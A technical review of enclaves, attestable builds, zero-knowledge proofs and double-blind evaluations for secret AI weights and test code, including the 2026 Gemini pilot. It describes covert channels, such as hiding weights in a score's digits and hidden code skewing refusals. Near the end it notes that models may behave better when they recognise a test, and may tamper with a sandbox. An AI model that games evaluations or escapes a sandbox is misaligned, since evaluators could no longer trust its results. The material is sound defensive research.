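The user knows that the program came from the source behind a certain commitment, but not whether that source is any good. To have it checked, the developer can give a reviewer the source and the random number under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer recomputes the commitment from them, reads the code, and signs a statement that names the commitment and describes the findings. If the manifest contains the same commitment, the user knows that the reviewer read the version that went into the program.

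Hugenroth and colleagues suggest publishing such statements in the log alongside the build certificates. The log's monitors could then confirm that a program came from audited source and that no revocation notice applies to it. The evaluators now embedded at OpenAI might be able to act as reviewers, since they have access to source code. In the two-secret build, one reviewer should ideally read the source and the patch together, because a backdoor could be split between the two. The contractor would then have to trust that reviewer as well.

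This arrangement is secure only if the developer, which has a motive to cheat, cannot create two versions of its source with the same hash. Otherwise, it could show the reviewer the harmless version and build the other. Arko and Asad note that Git, the most common system for storing source code, identifies files with SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. The manifest should therefore use a newer function, such as SHA-256, for every file.

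Software can do part of the review without showing the source to anyone. In Imamura's "attestable audit", an enclave runs agreed checking tools on the secret source and signs the results together with the source hash. The tools might look for known security mistakes or use an AI model to read the code. A user can confirm that the audited source is the source that was built by comparing the hashes in the audit and build certificates. Imamura's prototype, which covers only the audit, runs a simple security scanner called Bandit on a Python script and produces a valid signed result.

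A developer could run many such audits and publish only the favorable results. To prevent this, Imamura proposes that users decide in advance which tools and settings they require. A clean result from a weak scanner is weak evidence, so for a large training program an automated audit can supplement a human reviewer but can hardly replace one.

### SLSA, in-toto and Sigstore

Several existing standards cover parts of this process, so the two parties do not need to invent their own formats for those parts. The in-toto framework defines a common structure for statements about software. Each statement identifies a file by its hash, names the type of claim and gives the claim. The manifest, the reviewer's findings and the audit result could all be in-toto statements about the same build.

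SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a build record should contain and grades the process that produced it. Level 1 requires a build record, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing keys away from the code being built. Arko and Asad claim that Kettle meets the level 3 requirements through hardware. The hardware does keep the signing key away from the build, but without an inner sandbox the build can still interfere with the record that the key signs. Hugenroth and colleagues propose a new level 4 for attestable and reproducible builds.

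A standard SLSA record would reveal too much in the running example because it gives the source's address and lists every library. The parties would have to replace the address with the two commitments. To keep the list of libraries secret, Kettle puts the hashes of all the inputs in a Merkle tree, so the developer can publish just the root hash. If someone later finds a serious flaw in a library, the developer can prove that its program used the repaired version without revealing the other libraries.

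The developer could create the ordinary code signature with Sigstore, a system for signing software and recording the signatures in a public log. Sigstore makes the signing visible but does not show how the program was built, so it complements the build certificate. Even a log of hashes reveals when and how often the developer builds its software, so the parties may prefer to publish only the certificates for released versions.

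### Proving a compilation without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the enclave's signature. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (Ron and Monperrus, 2026) runs the compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a simulated computer that produces a mathematical proof of what it did. The machine records every instruction and memory access and turns them into a system of equations. The proof shows that the equations have a solution, and it is practically impossible to produce unless the compiler ran correctly on the given source.

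Ron and Monperrus used the RISC Zero virtual machine and ChibiCC, a small teaching compiler of about 10,000 lines. The developer and the user first agree on the compiler's hash. The developer then runs the compiler and sends the user a "receipt" with the proof, the hash of the source and the compiled output. They tested this on 200 randomly generated C programs and 52 files from two cryptographic libraries. The table gives median times, except in the last column.

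| Test files | Ordinary compilation | Compilation with proof | Checking the proof | Slowest compilation with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random programs | 0.0092 s | 78.9 s | 49.9 s | 979 s |
| 31 files from OpenSSL | 0.0021 s | 80.6 s | 48.6 s | 105 s |
| 21 files from libsodium | 0.0023 s | 82.3 s | 48.8 s | 137 s |

The system rejected every attempt to substitute the compiler, change the source or output, or reuse an old receipt. But compiling a typical random program took more than 8,000 times as long as usual. At that rate, the 54-minute Clang build would take most of a year, though this estimate is rough because the compilers and machines differ. The receipts are large: 2.8 megabytes for the median random program and 114 megabytes for the largest.

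Checking was also slow, though Ron and Monperrus correctly note that it took less work than creating the proof. Checking the receipt for a typical random program took 50 seconds, enough time for a user with the source to recompile the program about 5,000 times. For files this small, the proof is useful mainly to people who do not have the source and so cannot recompile.

The published system does not yet work for secret source code, because the user's software needs a copy of the source to hash. The software could instead compare the hash in the receipt with one that a reviewer has signed. The developer would also have to switch on the feature that keeps the intermediate steps secret, which Ron and Monperrus did not need for public code. The developer could also add a random comment to the source so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash.

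Other limits would remain. ChibiCC handles only part of the C language, and the researchers avoided files that used unsupported features. The proof covers one file at a time and ends at assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions that other tools must still turn into a program. The user's receipt includes this code, which usually reveals more than a finished program does. The most important limit for the running example is that whoever creates the proof has to see everything that goes into the compiler. A developer can prove that it compiled its own secret source correctly, but cannot include the contractor's patch without reading it.

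### What each method asks the user to trust

| | Reproducible build | Attestable build | Zero-knowledge compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user must trust | At least one person who repeated the build, and their machine | The chip maker, the builder image, and the host not to attack the hardware | The mathematics of the proof and the software that implements it |
| Who sees the secret source | Everyone who repeats the build | Nobody, if the enclave holds | Whoever creates the proof |
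| Extra time to build | None, but each checker repeats the whole build | 14 to 62 per cent in the prototype | Thousands of times longer |

Users of all three methods must also trust the compiler and whoever reviewed the source, since a malicious compiler or patch would pass every check. The enclave is the only practical choice of the three when there are two secrets to protect. Zero-knowledge compilation may suit a developer with a small, critical piece of its own code, such as the part that checks attestation reports before releasing the weights.

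Hugenroth and colleagues also propose combining methods by repeating a reproducible build in enclaves from several chip makers. If the results match, the user can trust the program as long as any one of the makers is honest, since a forger would have to defeat every enclave. This works well for public source, but it increases the risk to secret source because a thief could steal the code by breaking any one of the enclaves.

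## Fine-tuning secret weights and signing the result

Once the developer and the contractor agree on a training program, they can run it in an enclave to train and test the adapter. The steps resemble those of a secret build, but the result is harder to certify because repeating a training run on the same data usually gives slightly different weights, while recompiling the same code can give an identical program.

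### The procedure

Each step prevents somebody from cheating:

1. The developer hashes the base weights, encrypts them and gives the contractor the hash. Otherwise, it could load a different model for the test and later present the score as that of its product. The hash must cover the unencrypted weights, because the enclave will recompute it after decryption.
2. The contractor publishes commitments to its dataset and test set. Otherwise, it could choose easier or harder questions once training had finished, or deny having supplied data that later turned out to be harmful.
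3. Both sides sign a recipe that lists the training software, the adapter's size, the settings and the stopping rule. Otherwise, whoever controls the run could try several versions and report the most flattering one.
4. Each side goes through the attestation checklist. Otherwise, the host could run a program that copies both secrets.
5. Both sides release their decryption keys to the enclave, which decrypts the files and checks them against the hash and the commitments. Otherwise, either side could register one file and supply another.
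6. The enclave trains the adapter with the network off. Otherwise, code from one side could send out the other side's secrets.
7. The enclave checks that the adapter has the agreed size and format and that no test question appears in the training data, then runs the test. Otherwise, a contractor paid by results could train the adapter on the answers.
8. The enclave encrypts the adapter with a public key that the developer put in the recipe. Otherwise, the host could copy the adapter on its way out.
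9. The enclave encrypts the score for the contractor. Otherwise, the developer could report a score of its own.
10. The enclave writes a manifest and requests an attestation report that covers the manifest's hash. Otherwise, the developer could pass off another adapter as the one that took the test.
11. The enclave erases its keys and shuts down, and both sides block further key releases. Otherwise, the host could keep the machine running until somebody found a way in.

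The program can stop training after a fixed number of steps, or when the error on a held-out part of the dataset stops improving. It should not use the test set to decide when to stop, because it would then be choosing the adapter that happens to suit the test questions, and the score would be too high.

The recipe should also limit the number of runs. Neither side can test the job alone, because the developer lacks the dataset and the contractor lacks the weights. But each additional run gives the developer another adapter to study and both sides another chance at a good score. Each side can enforce the limit by releasing its key only once.

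The job would take about 27 hours at the slowdown Asad and Grunseid measured for 16-bit training, and a crash near the end could lose nearly all of that work. Training programs save checkpoints to prevent this, but an enclave loses its keys when it shuts down. One solution is for the enclave to encrypt each checkpoint, split the key into two secret shares and send one to each side. A new enclave can then resume only if both sides agree. Both sides should also compare the step number, because the host might supply an old checkpoint.

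The host carries every message and can block any of them. If the developer rents the machine, the developer could take the adapter and cut the connection before the score leaves. The enclave can prevent this by sending the score and releasing the adapter only after the contractor returns a signed receipt. The contractor could withhold the adapter by refusing to sign, but the contract can make payment depend on the receipt.

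### What the signature covers

The manifest for the adapter contains the hashes of the base weights, the recipe and the adapter, and the commitments to the dataset and test set. It also records how many steps the program completed and whether it restarted from a checkpoint. The hash of the base weights is essential because an adapter is a set of corrections to particular numbers, and loading it onto another version of the model would give different behaviour. Since only the contractor is supposed to learn the score, the manifest should contain a commitment to it, which the contractor can later open to prove the score to a customer or regulator.

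The developer will probably change the weights again after the job. Companies often merge an adapter into the base weights to save time, or round the weights to fewer bits to save memory. Either operation produces a file whose hash is not in the manifest. The developer can keep the record intact by doing this work in an enclave too and having the enclave sign another manifest that refers to the earlier one.

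Customers also need an ordinary signature from the publisher, for which the Open Source Security Foundation's Model Signing project provides a format. A model usually comes as several files, including its settings and the table that turns text into tokens. The signature covers a list of all their hashes, so nobody can replace a file unnoticed. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) calls the project a crucial building block but notes that tracing a model's full history requires additional mechanisms.

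### Why a second run gives different weights

Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round the result after each operation, so the order of a sum can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

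A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of small units and combines their results in an order that depends on the chip, the software and sometimes which unit finishes first. Because each addition is rounded, a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Each training step builds on the weights from the previous step, so these differences spread and the finished adapter has a different hash. Someone who repeated the run and got a different hash could not tell whether rounding or tampering had caused it.

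Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on the same machine, and most training software has a mode for this. A reproducible one gives the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware as well. The order of addition is only one obstacle to reproducibility:

- Some chips calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again.
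- Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but Nvidia's normally keep them.
- Each maker's random number generator produces a different sequence from the same seed.
- Changing the number of GPUs usually changes the order in which a program reads its training examples.

Whoever certifies an adapter can therefore attest to the original run (as the procedure above does), remove the variation so that a second run matches exactly, or repeat parts of the run and accept small differences.

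### Making training repeatable

The company Gensyn built a library called RepOps to remove the variation. *Verde* (2025) describes how it rewrites common operations so that every machine does them in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn used RepOps to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They also made each random number depend only on the seed and that number's position in the sequence, and arranged the training text in an order that stays the same however many GPUs share the work.

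Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a single step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and compare the result exactly. One machine would take too long to repeat the whole run, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps. This method works because everything is public. In the running example, repeating a step requires both secrets, so only another enclave could do it.

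Fixing the order of operations makes training slower. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites an earlier effort to rewrite the GPU's programs in this way, which slowed matrix multiplication by about 20 per cent. The same paper reports that DeepSeek-V4's training software is deterministic from end to end, so at least one leading developer thought the effort worthwhile.

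*CertiSum* (2026) avoids some of the loss by using very short numbers. When the program multiplies four-bit numbers and adds up the products in a 32-bit register, the register can often hold the exact sum, so nothing needs rounding and the order of addition doesn't matter. The software works out when this is certain and uses slower exact methods elsewhere. It produced identical training states on AMD and Nvidia GPUs, and often ran faster than ordinary 16-bit training. That comparison favours CertiSum because four-bit arithmetic is already faster than 16-bit. A developer that wants to train in 16 bits cannot use the method.

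Repeatable training would let the two sides run the job in enclaves from different chip makers and compare the hashes, although, as with secret source code, each extra enclave is another place where the weights could be stolen. Repeatability could also help settle disputes, which would take less computation. If the contractor suspected something had gone wrong at step 1,800, a new enclave could start from the nearest checkpoint and repeat only the steps in question.

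### Records signed by the hardware

Attesting to the original run avoids the problem of repeating it, because the enclave signs a record of what it did. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. A script inside an Intel SGX enclave hashes the dataset and the recipe, trains the model, hashes the result and obtains a signature over all the hashes. A second enclave can test the model and sign its accuracy together with the model's hash. Anyone who sees the same model hash in both records knows that the tested model was trained on that dataset.

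The tests covered six small models, with between 12,290 and 14.7 million weights, and ran only on CPUs. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32 per cent to the training time, and 0.01 per cent or less for the four larger models. These figures exclude the slowdown from the enclave itself, because the baseline training also ran in an enclave. The method is too slow to be practical for training large models. The larger of two film-review classifiers, with two million weights, took 59 hours to train.

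The signature should add little time in the running example too. Laminator's software hashed its training data at roughly 90 to 500 megabytes per second. At those rates, hashing the 140 gigabytes of base weights would take between five and 26 minutes, compared with 27 hours of training.

Atlas, developed at Intel Labs, keeps such records for a model's whole history. Each time someone processes the data, trains the model or tests it, software in a TDX enclave writes a signed record of the inputs and outputs, which includes the hashes of the inputs' own records. A verifier can follow these hashes from the finished model back to the original data. The prototype uses C2PA, a format created to show where photos and videos come from, and stores the records in a modified version of Sigstore's public log.

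Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on fine-tuning BERT (a small language model) and a program that ranks search results. They report that training took less than 8 per cent longer, but they call the tests preliminary and give no detailed measurements. The prototype did not attest GPUs, so a developer could not use it unchanged for a model that needs GPUs.

None of this published work describes a contractor modifying a proprietary frontier model in an enclave. Laminator's models were tiny, Atlas used open ones, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic excluded fine-tuning from their design paper's scope. Trask and colleagues ran a Google model in their test but did not change its weights. The procedure above therefore combines parts that researchers have mostly tried separately. A company may have carried out the whole procedure without announcing it, since such contracts are usually private.

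### Checking a sample of the training

A developer may not want to train in an enclave, perhaps because its model needs more machines than current confidential hardware can connect. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes AFTune for this situation. The contractor gives the developer its dataset, and the developer trains on ordinary GPUs without revealing the weights. The contractor can later check that the developer followed the recipe.

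AFTune divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The developer saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the contractor. After training, the contractor picks some blocks at random. An enclave on an ordinary processor loads them one at a time, repeats each calculation and compares the results. It also checks that the numbers leaving one block are the ones that entered the next, so the developer cannot add extra training between blocks.

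Random checks are good at finding widespread tampering but often miss small amounts of it. If the developer tampers with 1 per cent of the blocks, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered block. If it tampers with ten blocks out of 10,000, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples can be enough to insert a backdoor, so small-scale tampering may be more important to catch.

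The processor and the GPU round differently, so the enclave has to accept small discrepancies. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), no one has shown that such tolerances are safe against someone who hides changes within them. The paper's software exactly reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor, provided the checker knows which GPU did the original work. It succeeded every time on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. A system like AFTune could use this to require exact matches for the matrix products, but would still need a way to reproduce the other operations.

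Jin and colleagues argue that enclaves have too little memory and computing power for training large models. That objection is fair for the largest models but not for the running example, where eight B200s in one protected group have ten times the memory that the base weights occupy. AFTune would also be a poor fit because the contractor would have to show its dataset to the developer. It suits a customer who trusts the developer with the data but does not trust it to follow instructions.

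### Proving the training mathematically

Zero-knowledge proofs can cover training as well as compilation, but the first proofs of training worked only for very small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, including Garg and others' 2023 system for logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and Kaizen, a 2024 system for small image classifiers.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to adapters for language models with up to 13 billion weights. Its proof covers the model's predictions, the backward pass and the update to the adapter. In the table, "commitment" is the time taken to commit to the secret numbers.

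| System | What it proves | Number of weights | Commitment | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and others | Training of a logistic regression | 1,000 | 3,690 s | 600 s |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 218 s | 882 s |
| Liao and colleagues | One adapter training step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 156–554 s | 122–249 s |
| Liang and colleagues | The model's score on one 512-token text | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 138–206 s | 41–59 s |

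Checking one of Liao and colleagues' proofs takes less than four seconds, but creating enough of them for a real job would take too long. For the slowest 13-billion-weight model, the commitment and proof together took about 13 minutes per example. At that rate, a modest job with 2,500 steps of 16 examples each would take about a year on one GPU, and the running example's model is five times as large.

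Liang and colleagues reduce the work by proving how well the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some text, so the trainer cannot tailor them to the test. The trainer then proves that the committed weights produce a certain score on that text. The time needed for the proof does not depend on the length of training.

The published times are sums of separate measurements of the model's operations on artificial data, so a complete proof might take longer. For a 13-billion-weight model, the sum was 131 seconds. Committing to the weights took roughly 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, which suggests about two and a half hours for the running example. The developer would have to commit to the weights only once for each version of the model.

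This kind of proof does not show which dataset and recipe produced the weights. It also reveals the test questions to the developer, so the contractor could use them only once. Proofs of the training itself have the same drawback here as zero-knowledge compilation, because the prover must see both the weights and the dataset. They are more useful to a company that owns both and wants to convince a regulator.

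### Training without bringing both secrets together

Some methods let the contractor train on its own machines without protected hardware or the slow arithmetic of MPC. In 2023, Xiao, Lin and Han proposed offsite-tuning. The developer gives the contractor a few layers of the real model and a stand-in for the rest, made by removing some layers and compressing the others. The contractor trains the real layers attached to the stand-in and returns them, and the developer puts them back into the full model.

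The developer never sees the dataset, though the returned layers may contain traces of it. The contractor keeps some of the real weights and a weaker working copy of the model. The developer has to choose how much weaker to make the copy. A close copy gives the contractor most of the model's value, but layers trained against a crude one fit the full model badly. The contractor also cannot test the final model on its own machine, and the developer has no evidence of which data the contractor used.

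Split training uses the real model but divides its layers between the two sides. The contractor runs the first few layers on its data and sends the resulting activations to the developer, which runs the middle layers. The contractor also runs the last layers, because language models learn by predicting the next token and calculating the error requires the text. After each batch, the two sides pass gradients back through the layers in reverse order. The developer keeps most of its weights, but the contractor receives the first and last layers.

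The activations can reveal the contractor's data. In most language models, the activations at each position depend only on the token there and the ones before it. The developer supplied the first layers, so it can run them on every possible first token, perhaps 100,000 of them, until the activations match, then repeat this for each later token to recover the whole text. Adding random noise or retraining the first layers makes this harder but does not reliably prevent it, and too much noise spoils the training. Split training is therefore not an adequate substitute for an enclave when the data is sensitive, such as a hospital's patient records.

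## Testing secret weights with secret test code

Testing has more practical evidence behind it than building or training. In 2026, Google let two outside organisations test one of its private models in an enclave, using prompts that Google could not see. Testing adds a difficulty because the evaluator's program may be as secret as its data. A scoring program reveals what the evaluator is looking for, and the developer's code reveals how its model works. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing arrangements for outside testing did too little to protect both sides' secrets, especially the evaluator's.

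### The 2024 pilot

The first trial was a rehearsal with no real secrets. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran it in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI). GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, replaced AISI's private tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they wanted to find out whether two organisations could agree on a computation, since others had already studied the hardware.

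Each organisation ran OpenMined's PySyft software on a server. The server held the real asset and a mock with the same format but invented contents. A researcher at either organisation could write test code in Python, try it on the mocks, and submit it with rules about its inputs, its outputs and how it would run. Staff at both organisations then read the code and the rules, checked the enclave's attestation and approved the submission. The servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave, which had an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 and ran on Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

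With everyone on a single call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent nearly 27 minutes writing and approving the computation. Beers and Toner report that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and data were in the enclave. The two accounts probably count different parts of the exercise. Neither figure indicates how long a serious test would take. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues do not report how long each organisation took to approve the pilot internally, although they had listed this as something to measure.

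They reported several gaps. The researcher could see the model's full architecture (the number, type and arrangement of its layers), which is public for GPT-2 but a trade secret for most new commercial models. A larger model would need a cluster of enclaves, and the timing of messages between its GPUs might reveal something about the model. Participants found the security evidence too technical and asked for something like the padlock in a web browser.

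Another limit of the pilot was that both sides read and signed all the code, so it showed how to hide data but not a program.

### Linking a test result to the model in use

A customer who reads a model's test score cannot usually tell whether the tested model is the one answering their questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a protocol that connects the two in three steps:

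1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the test enclave, another enclave compresses it by rounding its weights to fewer bits. It signs a record that links the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one.
2. **Audit.** The developer loads the model into a new enclave, and the auditor loads the test code and questions. The enclave runs the code in a sandbox, which outputs a single overall result. The enclave then signs a record linking the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and publishes it in a public log.
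3. **Use.** The customer connects to an enclave that looks up the record and refuses to load a model whose hash doesn't match. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the test result.

The last step also gives the customer evidence against the auditor. If an approved model gives a dangerous answer, the customer can take the signed answer to a regulator and show that the test missed something.

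The auditor shows the test code to the regulator but not to the developer. To protect the developer, the sandbox stops the code from interfering with the rest of the enclave, and the rules allow only one result out.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which could not use a GPU. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, with its eight billion weights rounded to four bits each. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, summaries of news articles and toxic conversations. The researchers compared the enclave with two ordinary CPU set-ups running the same compressed model, and with a GPU running the uncompressed one.

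| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The reported overhead of 2.2 times compares the cost per token in the first two rows. Most of it comes from the higher rental price, because the enclave was only about 10 per cent slower than the same number of ordinary cores but needed a larger machine at twice the price. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU, according to Schnabl and colleagues' own table. They give the figure as 21.7 times, but that is the table's ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead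 to about five times, which looks pessimistic compared with the slowdowns measured on confidential GPUs.

The preparation step is the weak point, because the signed record proves that the compressed model came from the full one but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower on the multiple-choice questions. Much of this gap came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read, since accuracy rose to 57.4 per cent when those answers were excluded. Compression is a bigger problem for a safety test, because rounding might change a few rare, dangerous answers while barely changing the average score. The best solution is to test the full model in an enclave large enough to hold it.

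### The 2026 tests of Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a "proprietary, frontier class AI model". In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test prompts. This time, both the weights and the prompts were actually secret.

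Google supplied the weights, the software that runs them and the cloud. OpenMined supplied PySyft, which handled the submission and approval of files and code. The first evaluator, a nonprofit called the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), used prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks. The second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

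AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives harmful responses. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. AVERI used a reserve set that no model had processed, with prompts about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Suppliers wrote these prompts under non-disclosure agreements, and MLCommons did not share them widely even within the groups that designed the benchmark.

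In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, one party starts and pays for the enclave, and both check its attestation. If the test code must fit closely with the model's code, each side can upload a mock for the other to work with. This is rarely necessary for a chat model, because the developer can name the standard interface it uses. Each side then uploads its files and code, with any secret lines blacked out. The other side reads what is visible, along with evidence from the enclave that the hidden lines obey certain restrictions. The enclave runs nothing until both sides approve. The parties decide in advance whether one or both will receive the result.

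For the Gemini test, the enclave was a single machine with an Intel TDX processor and one H100. Google streamed in the uncompressed weights. Its own serving program ran the model and exchanged data with the other software through a connection inside the machine. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's outputs, which its staff then graded.

The published accounts differ on what left the enclave. A diagram in *Double Blind Evals* shows only aggregate scores going to the evaluator. But if AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the outputs, they must have received the model's full responses. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Releasing the responses to AVERI posed little risk to Google, because any paying customer can get answers from the same model. The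 developer of an unreleased model would have more reason to insist on releasing only scores.

Trask and colleagues did not publish any scores, the number of prompts or the running time, so the pilot provides no public evidence about how safe Gemini is. Their figure for computing overhead, less than 5 per cent, comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from a measurement of the Gemini test. The pilot does show that the lawyers and security staff of Google and two evaluators could agree to put real secrets into a shared enclave, which was the main thing in doubt after 2024. The model's score on MLCommons' public practice prompts would have been a useful addition, because a much better score on those than on the reserve set might have pointed to contamination.

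The participants' claim to be first depends on its wording. *TRUCE* (2024) had already proposed running secret models on secret benchmarks in confidential GPUs, and MLCommons' medical platform, MedPerf, had evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in the same Google service that hosted the Gemini test. "Frontier-class" is also a generous description of a model that fits on one GPU. The participants may well be the first to do this with a commercial language model, though companies seldom publicise such contracts.

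Google also chose which weights to load, and the procedure has no equivalent of the last step in *Attestable Audits*. Users of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite today have to trust Google that it is the model AVERI tested.

### Code that neither side may read

In the running example, the developer doesn't want the contractor to see the code that runs its model, because the code reveals the architecture, and the contractor doesn't want the developer to see its scoring program. If each has to approve a program it cannot read, either program could be written to steal the other party's secrets.

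Trask and colleagues base their solution on the fact that large programs consist of small, familiar operations. A language model is a long series of steps such as multiplying two matrices or adding two lists of numbers. The order and size of the steps may be secret, but the steps themselves come from public libraries such as PyTorch. The developer can therefore show most of its code and hide the rest. A checking tool in the enclave, syft-restrict, reads the hidden lines and confirms that they call only functions on an approved list. The list includes functions that do arithmetic and excludes any that open a network connection or write data where it could leave the enclave.

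The contractor might then see a program that reads a prompt, does something hidden and returns some text. It would know that the hidden part can only calculate, but not how many layers the model has.

The checker has to be strict for this to work, because a Python program can build a function's name while running or call a forbidden function under another name. The checker should reject any line whose effect it cannot determine in advance. Each function on the list must also be safe in every use. For example, PyTorch's standard function for loading a saved model can run code hidden in the file if the programmer turns off its default protection.

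The approved list protects the two sides unequally. The developer's hidden code can read the contractor's prompts, since it has to answer them, but it cannot send them out directly. It could leak them only by hiding them in something the developer later receives, such as an error message, a log or a saved file. If all output goes to the contractor, as the responses went to AVERI, the prompts are fairly safe.

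The running example is harder to secure because the developer gets the adapter, and hidden code could store the test questions in it during the test. The enclave should therefore hash the adapter before decrypting the test set, and release only the version that matches the hash.

The hidden code could give the contractor a false score even if the prompts stay secret. Using only approved arithmetic, it could push the model towards a refusal whenever a prompt mentions a pathogen.

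The developer's weights are harder to protect. The contractor's hidden test code cannot reach the network either, but the contractor is supposed to receive its result. If the code has access to the weights, one hidden line can copy some of them into that result. Even a single score could hold two 16-bit weights in its extra digits, since 0.812 printed with 13 more digits still looks like an ordinary fraction. Stealing 70 billion weights this way would take 35 billion runs, but an output with thousands of responses or measurements would carry far more per run.

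Trask and colleagues specify that the evaluator's list of functions must exclude any that leak intellectual property. But whether a function leaks depends on the data it handles, which a list of function names doesn't control. Copying and adding, for example, are harmless with test scores but not with weights. It is safer to prevent the test code from accessing the weights.

The developer and the contractor could do this by dividing the job among three programs in the enclave:

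- The model program contains the weights and the developer's hidden code. It takes in a prompt and returns text, and it has no other connection.
- The test program contains the contractor's questions and hidden scoring code. It sees the model's answers but never the weights.
- A short program that both sides have read passes text between the other two and releases the score, rounded to an agreed number of digits.

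The first two would each run in a sandbox, as the test code does in *Attestable Audits*. Neither side would have to rewrite its code with approved functions, because the operating system would block forbidden actions whatever functions the code called. But a flaw in the sandbox could expose everything, so the parties could also use the approved list wherever the code allows.

The evaluators could not inspect all of the code for Gemini or have it checked against the list. Google's software contains proprietary functions that are not in any public library, and Trask and colleagues decided that replacing them would be too much work for the project. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it. The problem is likely to recur, because specially written code helps make a leading model fast and is among the things its developer most wants to hide.

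AVERI therefore relied on Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. Google wrote the hidden code, ran the cloud and verified the attestation. Its serving program used a local connection, as in the three-program layout, but Trask and colleagues do not describe what would have prevented the program from opening other connections. Mutual approval also does not replace a sandbox. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) warns that PySyft versions up to 0.9.5, which are older than the version in the Gemini test, ran approved code without proper isolation.

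Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test a model's hacking skills. If the model tampered with its sandbox, they write, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But ordinary attestation covers only startup, so the enclave would need a separate monitor to detect later changes.

### Tests that look inside the model

All these tests used only prompts and answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to a model's internals remains "highly limited" and depends on the developer's discretion. Answers alone can mislead, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that it may do so without mentioning the test in its chain of thought. Evaluators who see only text could then wrongly conclude that the model behaves just as well outside tests.

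Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank that timed the recording of activations in an enclave, has designed a system for this kind of testing. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper by McCann-Sayles and Verma for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes the system, which combines an enclave with two other parts. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" lets the evaluator request particular measurements without reading the weights. The other part controls what leaves the enclave and limits how much an evaluator can extract. The design includes four kinds of access.

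| Access | What the evaluator does | What it can reveal beyond the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations | Saves the numbers that pass between layers | Whether the model recognises a test, or holds knowledge that it denies having |
| Steering | Changes the activations while the model runs | Whether the model behaves worse when it no longer seems to recognise a test |
| Expert routing | Records which of its specialised sub-networks the model uses for each token | Whether certain requests activate parts that ordinary prompts leave idle |
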